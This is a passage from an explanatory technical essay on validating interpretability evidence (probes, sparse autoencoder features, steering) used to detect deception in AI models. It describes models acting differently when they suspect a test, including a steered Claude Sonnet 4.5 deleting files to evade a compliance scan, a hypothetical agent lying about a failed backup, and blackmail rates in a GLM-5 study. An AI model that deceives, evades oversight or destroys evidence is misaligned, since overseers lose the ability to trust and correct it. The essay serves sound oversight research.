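The best remedy is to test the chosen feature on new cases. If the researchers retested all 184 lucky features on 20 new transcripts, the chance that any of them would separate those transcripts perfectly would be about 1 in 1,000. Researchers who retest only one feature don't need to correct its new hit rate and false alarm rate for the size of the dictionary. But they must not have used the new cases to make any of their choices, including the layer and the cut-off.

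Without fresh cases, researchers can correct for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by that number. Limiting the chance of any false alarm across 20 features to 1% per transcript would require a false alarm rate of 0.05% for each feature. By the 3/n rule, establishing such a low rate would take about 6,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which may be enough when an auditor plans to check every lead.

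Both corrections require knowing how many candidates there were, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Five layers, four ways of combining token scores and five cut-offs give 100 analyses of a single concept. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing down their plan before they look at the results. The plan should name the feature, the test cases, the cut-off and the result that would count against the claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the evidence for SAE features, notes that most papers don't state what result would count against their claims. It suggests that the label "deception" should fail if steering along the feature does not increase deceptive outputs.

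Psychologists adopted advance plans of this kind after many of their published findings failed to replicate. These plans are less suitable for exploration, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its recommendations. An auditor can reasonably follow up any striking feature, as long as they test it separately from the search that found it.

### Baselines that should fail

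A probe has many weights, so it can find a pattern where none exists. An activation in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, contains 2,304 numbers. A linear probe with one weight for each number, plus a constant, can fit any labels on 2,305 examples, even labels chosen by coin toss, unless the examples are arranged in an unusual way. Its accuracy on those training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the property.

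One check is to shuffle the labels, train the same probe again and test it on new cases, where it should do no better than guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for probes on small networks that had learned formal tasks. On one task with two possible answers, the probes trained on shuffled labels had an average accuracy between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. If a probe trained on shuffled labels does better than guessing, something is wrong with the procedure, such as copies of the same transcript being in both the training set and the test set.

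Ordinary shuffling does not detect when a probe has memorised something that recurs in the test cases. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The same words recur in new sentences, so a probe that memorises their tags will also do well on the test set.

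A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have achieved nearly all of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Limiting the network to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

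Other researchers doubt that selectivity measures only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but a control task gives it a single tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. A low control score can therefore mean that words are hard to identify from the activations, rather than that the probe is poor at memorising.

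Control labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would succeed at a task, based on its internal state at some position. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. Researchers could test a deception probe in the same way by shuffling the labels within each scenario. A probe that had only learned which scenarios contain many lies would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

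An untrained network is another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies that have random weights, using the formula

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

Probes for recognising positive film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. A random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe may still be able to pick out words such as "awful". Trained models can pass this test, however. For locating places on a map, probes on the later layers of a small model called Pythia clearly beat those on its random versions.

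A deception probe that fails this test could still have a high likelihood ratio, because the lie may be detectable from the words of the transcript. But a probe that works equally well on a random network isn't evidence of anything the model learned, such as a belief or an aim, and the auditor could have got the same information by reading the text.

Researchers can also compare a probe's direction with random directions, as they do in steering experiments. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used both random directions and random labels as controls, and found that the two controls differed more in spread than in average score. A single random direction is therefore a poor baseline, and researchers need to test enough of them to see how often a random direction scores as well as the feature.

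### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The untrained-network problem also affects SAEs. A common way to assess an SAE feature is to have one language model write a description of it and another use the description to predict where the feature fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. The prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on small models.

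However, features from the random models tended to fire on one word or a handful, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to more varied text. A description such as "fires on the word *file*" is easy to write and check, so it can earn a high score while revealing little about the model. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the result but thought the scoring method partly explained it.

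Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the underlying features, and it is most likely to miss the rare ones.

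The main experiments used real activations, mostly from Gemma 2 2B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires and how strongly, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move during training but must stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.
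- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which texts activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder.

If the standard measures detect meaningful features, fully trained SAEs should beat all three easily. The interpretability measure was how accurately GPT-4o-mini could use a written description of a feature to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.50. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing tests whether changing a few features can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model say that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French.

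The headline results were 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The full results for one type of SAE are less even:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance captured | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
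| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for causal editing from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline did as well on the other task. Reporting the best of three baselines for each measure is itself a small selective search. Across two types of SAE and three layers from two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. If training made no difference, we would expect only one or two significant results in each set of 30. Training therefore helps on these measures, but often only slightly.

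These results seriously undermine the use of a high interpretability or probing score as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Multiple comparisons partly explain the sparse probing result. The SAEs had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in a dictionary of that size will match a concept by chance.

These results do much less to weaken the evidence from a feature whose hit rate and false alarm rate researchers have measured on fresh cases. An auditor relies on when a feature fires, which the encoder was free to learn in both decoder baselines. The frozen-encoder baseline is more relevant to audits. It scored lowest on single-feature probing, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Even a feature with a random encoder would be good evidence of deception if it reliably fired on new deceptive transcripts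 and not on honest ones. Its random origin would only cast doubt on whether the model uses it. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) gives defenders of SAEs some support. In its ablation evaluation, which involved removing features and observing what changed, a trained SAE did 2.1 times as well as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as well as a soft-frozen one. The paper attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. The advantage also depended on how tightly the researchers froze the baseline, so there may be no single figure for how far trained SAEs surpass random ones.

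### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

A gap of 0.03 between two SAEs may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For single-feature probing, a difference between two single-run scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. The headline gap of 0.03 on sparse probing is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which lowers the threshold. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 there is more likely to be real.

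Two of the tests, which measure what happens to simple classifiers when researchers remove the features most closely tied to a concept, had worse problems. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, so anyone relying on them would have chosen an SAE with less training. Chanin also trained four similar variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants, and four of the seven measured only reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The most reliable test of feature quality was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

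### Whether retraining finds the same features

SAE training starts from random numbers, so researchers can retrain from a different start and check whether a feature reappears. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Mechanistic Validity says that overlap between two training runs is low for most of a dictionary and that strong features are more stable, but it gives no figures.

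Finding a feature's counterpart in another SAE also means searching thousands of candidates, so some matches will look good by chance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains an SAE on images five times, each from a different starting point, and matches the features between runs. To account for chance matches, it also trains five SAEs with random decoders as controls. A match is informative only if it is closer than those the controls produce.

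An unstable feature can still be useful evidence. If an auditor measures its hit rate and false alarm rate with one SAE and then uses the same SAE in the audit, it doesn't matter that another training run would have produced different features. But the rates don't carry over to a new SAE just because it has a feature with the same label, and developers will usually need a new SAE for a new model. Instability also weakens the case that the feature is part of how the model works. If researchers retrain an SAE until a striking feature appears, every run adds to the number of candidates they should correct for.

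Features can be unstable within a single SAE as well. One common design keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the features of such SAEs, trained on GPT-2, stayed active. When they raised the number kept from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. Features that had scored just above the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

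Strategic deception is probably rare in most transcripts, so a feature for it could easily be fragile. In that case, its failure to fire would be weak evidence of honesty, because it might have fired on slightly different wording. When such a feature fires, an auditor can paraphrase the passage several times and check whether it keeps firing.

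## Ruling out other things the feature may track

A feature that keeps firing after a paraphrase does not depend on the exact wording, but it may still track something other than deception. Deceptive transcripts often differ from ordinary ones in other ways, since they may also mention secrets, involve role-play or set a harder task. A feature that tracks any of these differences will fire more often on deceptive transcripts. Because that correlation is real, testing whether it arose by chance will not reveal the problem.

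In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers write down two to five rival explanations, test them, and report which ones remain plausible. For a deception feature, these might include the topic of lying, particular words, a fictional frame, a persona and task difficulty. To test one of these factors, researchers need cases where it is present but the model is honest.

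### A design with four matched cases

Suppose an AI agent runs backups for a user. Researchers write four prompts about a failed backup, so that each reply contains the false sentence "The backup finished successfully":

- *Deceptive answer:* The log shows the failure, but the agent has a reason to hide it and tells the user that the backup succeeded.
- *Honest answer about deception:* The user asks how a technician covered up the failure, and the agent accurately quotes the technician's lie.
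- *Fiction containing a lie:* The user asks for a story in which a technician lies about the backup.
- *Honest mistake:* The log wrongly records a success, and the agent repeats it.

A feature for false statements should fire in all four cases, and a feature for lying as a topic should fire in all but the honest mistake. A feature for the model's own deception should fire only on the deceptive answer. To estimate rates, researchers would need to repeat the design with many other tasks, keeping the replies similar in length and tone.

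To check whether the feature tracks persona, researchers can give the same character a reason to lie in one version and no reason in another. To check whether it tracks difficulty, they can compare deceptive answers with honest answers to questions that the model gets right equally often. Difficulty can be a strong alternative explanation. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict, before each answer began, whether it would be correct. On new kinds of argument, a few simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than any probe.

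Suppose the example feature fires in 80% of deceptive answers and at these rates in honest ones:

| Honest comparison group | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception after a firing, if 1 case in 10 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1% | 80 | 90% |
| Honest mistakes | 4% | 20 | 69% |
| Honest answers about deception | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Fiction containing lies | 40% | 2 | 18% |

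An auditor who can see that a transcript is a story should use the bottom row. For an automatic monitor that reads everything, the false alarm rate should be averaged over the honest transcripts it will read. If 95% of them are ordinary chat and 5% are an equal mix of the three near cases, the rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21.3%, or about 2%, and the ratio is 40. The near cases then cause more than half of the false alarms.

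### Near cases for the 2025 deception probes

Gupta and colleagues built near cases for two of the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. One probe had learned from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other from role-play scenarios. In the near cases, the model was not trying to fool anyone. In some, it completed facts sarcastically, played a game of "wrong answers only", or spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant. In others, it recited, paraphrased or translated lies from the role-play scenarios, for example as an actor rehearsing a student's excuse that his grandmother had needed surgery.

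Both probes had false alarm rates between 87% and 100% on sarcasm, the wrong-answers game, recitals and a set of counterfactual prompts. Even a hit rate of 100% would give a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, so a firing is almost no evidence that a statement is a lie rather than an actor's line. Both probes had false alarm rates below 36% on the alien, the paraphrases and the translations. On the medieval peasant, the role-play probe had a false alarm rate of 96%, while the other probe's was only 4%.

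These results are strong evidence against the claim that the probes detect an intention to deceive. However, someone using the probes to find statements the model knows are false could count the firings in the wrong-answers game as hits, since the model knows its answers there are false. The peasant's beliefs about evil spirits are false but sincere, so the 4% suggests that the instruction-trained probe responds to more than falsehood.

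The lower rates for paraphrases and translations may partly come from the scoring method. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole reply, including the remarks the model put around the lies, such as "Here's a paraphrased version". They also caution that the results may not apply to other probes or models.

Natarajan and colleagues cite a similar problem in 2024 work by Levy, where classifiers trained with related methods seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Such a classifier could appear to detect honesty very well in a test where all the honest cases were factual answers.

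### When a few words are enough

Particular words can also activate a feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied SAE features that supposedly detect reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, but the reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait" and "therefore".

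For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, including text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the features they examined met all their criteria for tracking reasoning.

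They also argue mathematically that the penalty on feature strengths in SAE training favours a single recurring cue over a behaviour that takes many forms. In their simplified model, with a penalty of λ per unit of strength, the SAE shrinks the activation's component along each direction by λ/2 and drops any component smaller than λ/2.

Suppose λ/2 is 0.2. A cue word adds a component of size 1 along one direction, while the reasoning itself adds a component of about the same total size, spread over 100 directions at roughly 0.1 each. The SAE keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8, which is 64% of its squared size, but by their theorem it keeps at most about 5% of the reasoning's squared size. The same could happen with deception, which takes many forms but often involves words such as "secret" and "hide". Real SAE training is more complicated, so this example shows only how SAEs could come to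 favour cue words.

Counterexamples found by a deliberate search show that a feature can fire without the property, but not how often it does. If text like the counterexamples is rare in an audit, the feature could still have a high likelihood ratio. Researchers can use the counterexamples to decide which near cases to collect, then measure the feature's false alarm rate on those cases.

### What a feature adds to the text and the output

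An auditor can usually read the transcript, and sometimes also has the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers. A feature deserves credit only for what it adds to this evidence:

added likelihood ratio = P(firing | deceptive, text and outputs) / P(firing | honest, text and outputs)

Suppose a flag from a text monitor has a likelihood ratio of 30 for deception, and the feature firing has a ratio of 80 on its own. If the feature fires in 90% of the deceptive transcripts the monitor flags and 45% of the honest ones it flags, then its firing multiplies the monitor's ratio by only 2. The combined ratio is 60, rather than the 2,400 obtained by multiplying 30 by 80.

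Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models represent how well the evidence supports a medical claim. The study used 20,611 claims with four grades of evidence, from high to very low, and trained linear probes on the activations of 22 models. The probes picked the right grade about 47% of the time. When asked directly, the models picked it only about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This seems to show that the activations held information about the strength of the evidence that the models' answers didn't reflect.

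However, a simple classifier that used only the words and character sequences in the claims did better than the probes. Its AUROC was 0.789, compared with a median of 0.718 for the probes and 0.757 for the best one. Adding the activations to the word-based score did not improve the AUROC for any model and lowered it by 0.056 on average. The activations may still contain extra information, because a well-fitted classifier could have ignored them and avoided the drop.

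A more direct check removed what the word-based score could explain, which left a correlation of only 0.114 between the probe's score and the true grade. Tayebi Arasteh reports that this was not significant for any model. That is surprising, because a correlation of this size would usually be significant with 3,093 test claims, so the activations may add a little information beyond the wording. The word-based classifier was also better at ranking pairs of claims with similar wording but different grades. Almost identical pairs would have been a better test, but the dataset contained very few.

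The same study shows how a direction for one property can seem to track another. In the original data, the direction for evidence strength predicted with an AUROC of 0.842 whether a claim was true. In a dataset where truth and evidence strength were unrelated, the AUROC fell to 0.504, which is no better than guessing.

A model's output scores can also explain much of a probe's apparent advantage. When Villuri and colleagues tested the small model that called every conclusion valid, the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on its activations reached 0.964, so the output scores alone achieved about 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. The probe's lead over these scores was 0.076 for this 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only 0.010 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

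These small leads can still matter as evidence. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 1% false alarm rate the smallest model's AUROCs correspond to likelihood ratios of about 27 for the output scores and 59 for the probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, with AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.989, the ratios are about 71 and 82.

Villuri and colleagues also checked how much of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone. When they removed the premises, the AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so the probe could often distinguish a valid conclusion from a false one without them. When the false conclusion used the same words but swapped who did what, removing the premises lowered the AUROC much more, from 0.915 to 0.592.

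In a separate test, the models wrote their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple measures of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.947 compared with 0.818. The activations did add information when the smallest model had to say whether an ant following directions would end up at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a classifier could not tell from the position alone whether it was correct. On short paths, the probe reached 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the output scores.

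Hollinsworth and colleagues try to design a test that can't be solved from the text alone. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint that favours another answer and sample up to 16 replies, looking for one that keeps the original answer and one that switches. This leaves 197 to 601 questions per model. Someone reading only the transcript doesn't know the model's original answer, so they can't tell which reply contradicts its belief.

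One other explanation for a probe's success remains. Every reply labelled deceptive follows the hint and every honest one resists it, so the probe could be detecting only that the model gave in to the hint. Researchers could test this by adding cases where the hint supports what the model already believes, so that following it is honest. They would also need to check that the hint didn't change the model's belief.

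### How features get their labels, and how labels go wrong

Researchers or a language model label an SAE feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. The label may therefore not fit passages that activate the feature more weakly, and it may change if the passages come from a different collection of text.

A label can also fail to describe what a feature does when it is active. *The Secret Agenda* looked for deception features by searching for labels that contained words such as "dishonesty" and "manipulation". That search would miss a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", yet turning that feature up to its maximum made the model produce guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.

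Fuzzing is one way to test whether a label predicts when its feature fires. A language model reads the label and passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks show where the feature fired strongly in the positive examples, and are arbitrary in the negative examples, where the feature didn't fire.

Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that one can often pass this test without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores fuzzing results for an SAE trained on GPT-2. Its positive examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the token where the feature fires most strongly, so the middle token is the peak in 91.3% of them. Chen answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. Across 500 random features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language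 models that read the labels.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the marks in the negative examples were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880. Another rule, which uses only the number of marks, reached 0.969.

These results don't show that the language models used the shortcut. For each of three models, the middle token pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 examples, and the models rarely gave that answer. Chen also had Jev, a commercial model, use the labels to predict how strongly 49 features would fire on each token. The average correlation with the true values was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples and 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random positions. The features ranked similarly on both sets, so there is no clear evidence that the shortcut changes which labels look best. On the ordinary text, swapping the labels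 between features reduced the correlation to 0.013, which shows that the real labels were informative.

A fuzzing score of 0.838 is hard to interpret unless readers also know the best score someone could get without the label. Chen recommends publishing both.

A feature's label can also be accurate without naming the property an auditor cares about. In the backup example, "text about someone lying" could correctly describe a feature that fires on the deceptive answer, the report about the technician and the story. For Anthropic's "strategic manipulation" feature, a useful near case would be one in which a model searches for the grading criteria because its user asked it to check its work against them.

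## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature can pass the test on every near case and still have no effect on what the model does, because it may be only a by-product of the computation that produces a lie. The label is more likely to be right if the model needs the feature to lie. Researchers test this by changing the feature while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

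### Removing, copying and adding a feature

A feature might fire when the agent in the earlier example falsely reports a successful backup. *Ablation* removes the feature, usually by setting its strength to zero or to its average. If the agent then admits that the backup failed, the feature was necessary for the lie in that situation. If the agent still lies, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for its removal.

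*Activation patching* copies the feature's value from one run into another. Researchers could copy the value from the deceptive run into a run where the agent has no reason to lie. If the agent then lies, that value was enough to cause the lie in that setting. Copying the honest value into the deceptive run tests whether the feature was necessary for the lie. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests, following a 2024 paper by Heimersheim and Nanda.

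The two tests, removing a feature and adding it, can give different results. Suppose the agent lies only when two features are active, one for knowing about the failure and one for having a reason to hide it. Removing either feature stops the lie, but adding one of them to a run that lacks both has no effect. If either feature is enough by itself, removing one from a run that has both doesn't stop the lie, but adding one to a run that lacks both causes it.

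Steering can add more of a direction than the model would ever produce by itself. It can therefore show that a direction can change behaviour, but not that it normally does.

Some early patching results were misleading. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 papers which found that conclusions can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output. Another 2024 paper, by Makelov and colleagues, found that patching can change the output through dormant pathways, parts of an activation that could affect the output but are normally inactive.

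Suppose, for example, that two of the numbers in an activation are (1, 0) when the agent lies and (−1, 0) when it is honest. The first number has no effect on later layers, and the second would have a strong effect but is always zero. A researcher copies the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the deceptive run into the honest one, which changes the honest run's numbers from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is no longer zero, so the output changes, and the diagonal looks like the feature that makes the agent lie, even though the model didn't use it in either original run.

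### How a causal result changes the odds that a label is right

Suppose an auditor is 50% confident that a feature labelled "deception" tracks deception. The auditor thinks steering towards the feature has a 70% chance of increasing lying if the label is correct and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If lying increases, the likelihood ratio in favour of the label is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5, and the auditor's confidence should rise to 78%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and confidence should fall to 27%.

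The 20% matters as much as the 70%. If steering with random directions of the same size increases lying half the time, because any large disturbance makes the model less careful, steering with a mislabelled feature would probably do so about half the time too. The ratio of 70% to 50% is only 1.4, so a successful test would raise the auditor's confidence from 50% to just 58%. Researchers steer with random directions to measure how often they increase lying.

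Greater confidence in the label also makes a firing stronger evidence of deception. Suppose the feature fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts whether or not the label is right, but fires in 1% of honest transcripts if the label is right and 40% if the feature really tracks fiction about lying. At 50% confidence in the label, the expected false alarm rate is 20.5% and the likelihood ratio of a firing is about 4. The successful steering test raises confidence to 78%, which lowers the rate to 9.7% and doubles the ratio to about 8. That is still far below 80, the ratio if the label were certain to be right. If researchers have already measured the feature's false alarm rate on cases like those in the audit, they should use that rate, and the steering result won't change the ratio.

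### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The main experiment used 100 prompts that tempt the model to do something unethical. In one, the model is a company's assistant and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without intervention, the model took a misaligned action on none of the 100 prompts, and it stated in over 80% of its responses that it suspected a test.

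The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Four were SAE features that had become more active on tests of this kind during training, with the labels "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Six more SAE features came from ad hoc searches and had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, made by subtracting the activations for one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from those for another, such as "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then suppressed each direction in turn, at every token.

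Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions and was 1–5% or zero for most of the others. Ten randomly chosen SAE features produced no misaligned actions when suppressed, although they also reduced mentions of a test somewhat.

With one of the contrastive vectors suppressed, the model did its routine work in the compliance scenario and then deleted the files. In its original response, it had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test. Anthropic therefore considers the change suggestive evidence that unvoiced awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. It may have stopped considering the ethics of its actions,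 or the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression produced at most a few misaligned actions, and on a test about financial crimes it produced none. Suppressing some directions made an earlier snapshot of the model misbehave more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate on the main test was about 11%. The final model never exceeded that rate.

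### What ten random features can rule out

If the direction with the highest rate of misaligned actions were no different from a random feature, it would be equally likely to take any rank among itself and the ten controls. It would therefore come first with a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%, which is the lowest p-value this design can give for a single direction. A p-value of 5% requires at least 19 controls, or 279 with a Bonferroni correction for having tried 14 directions.

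Solving this problem requires testing many directions, not more prompts. If steering had no effect, each of eight misaligned actions would be equally likely to occur in either run, so the chance that all eight would occur in the steered run is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. That is good evidence that this direction changed the model's behaviour, but not that directions related to testing differ from other directions. Even if 26% of all SAE features could produce misaligned actions, ten random ones would all fail to do so about 5% of the time.

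The 14 directions are more convincing as a group than individually. Suppose, for illustration, that seven of them produced misaligned actions and none of the ten controls did. If directions in both groups were equally likely to produce misaligned actions, the chance that all seven would come from the group of 14 would be about 1%. But this calculation treats the directions as independent, and several of them concern fiction, so the evidence would be weaker than that.

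The steering strength also affects the results. The researchers adjusted it by hand to get the largest effects they could without seriously degrading the model's output, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts. If they tuned the strength on the same 100 prompts, the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. They also tested the random features at a strength chosen for the other features. A fairer design would choose the strength on separate prompts, or test every direction at several strengths. Anthropic agrees that the field needs more systematic methods for this.

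The researchers gave all the SAE vectors the same length, including the random ones. But they multiplied the four contrastive vectors by a shared constant, which left their lengths unequal. A contrastive vector might therefore have had a larger effect only because it was longer than the controls. One of these four vectors led the model to delete the files.

Two vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues studied this using sentences in which the next word should be "is" or "are". They copied a group of features from a sentence with one answer into a sentence with the other, and counted how often the model's preference changed to match. Then they used a different method to calculate the strengths of the same features and rescaled the result to match the original patch. They compared matching by length with matching by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

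D = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities the model gives a possible next token before and after the change, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. On 304 new inputs, the original patch changed the preferred answer 175 times. When matched by total length, the alternative patch missed 11 of these changes and added one on another input. When matched by divergence, it reproduced every outcome. But on a smaller set of 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token came closest to the original effect, so neither matching by length nor matching by divergence is always better.

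In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, a random feature of the same length may have disturbed the model less than a feature related to testing. Researchers could scale up each random feature until it causes the same divergence as the testing-related feature. But that divergence would include the change in behaviour they are trying to explain, so the control might be too strict. Zhang and colleagues left the two possible answers out of the divergence calculation. Compared with no rescaling, this brought the effects closer together on "is" and "are" but moved them further apart on "himself" and "herself".

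### Directions that are supposed to do nothing

Steering a model along a random direction can also change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from a category of story events labelled "social". At one steering strength, a random direction reduced the share of these events by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Steering towards the category raised the share by 23.7 points compared with the random direction, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points. Steering had the intended effect under either comparison, but steering towards the category looks stronger than steering away only when the baseline is the random direction. The paper used only one random direction and describes this as a limited control.

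In later work on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used contrastive vectors as controls, building them from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It suppressed three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It also stated the suppression strength, which was roughly the highest that kept degraded outputs negligible. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users' misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

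However, a vector derived from neutral sentences may not be neutral. According to gentic.news, when a UK AI Security Institute team repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, a vector about where objects sit on a shelf changed the rate of blackmail as much as vectors about evaluation did. If that result holds up, it is a serious problem for studies with only a few controls, because an effect of evaluation vectors would be convincing only if it stood out from the effects of many unrelated vectors.

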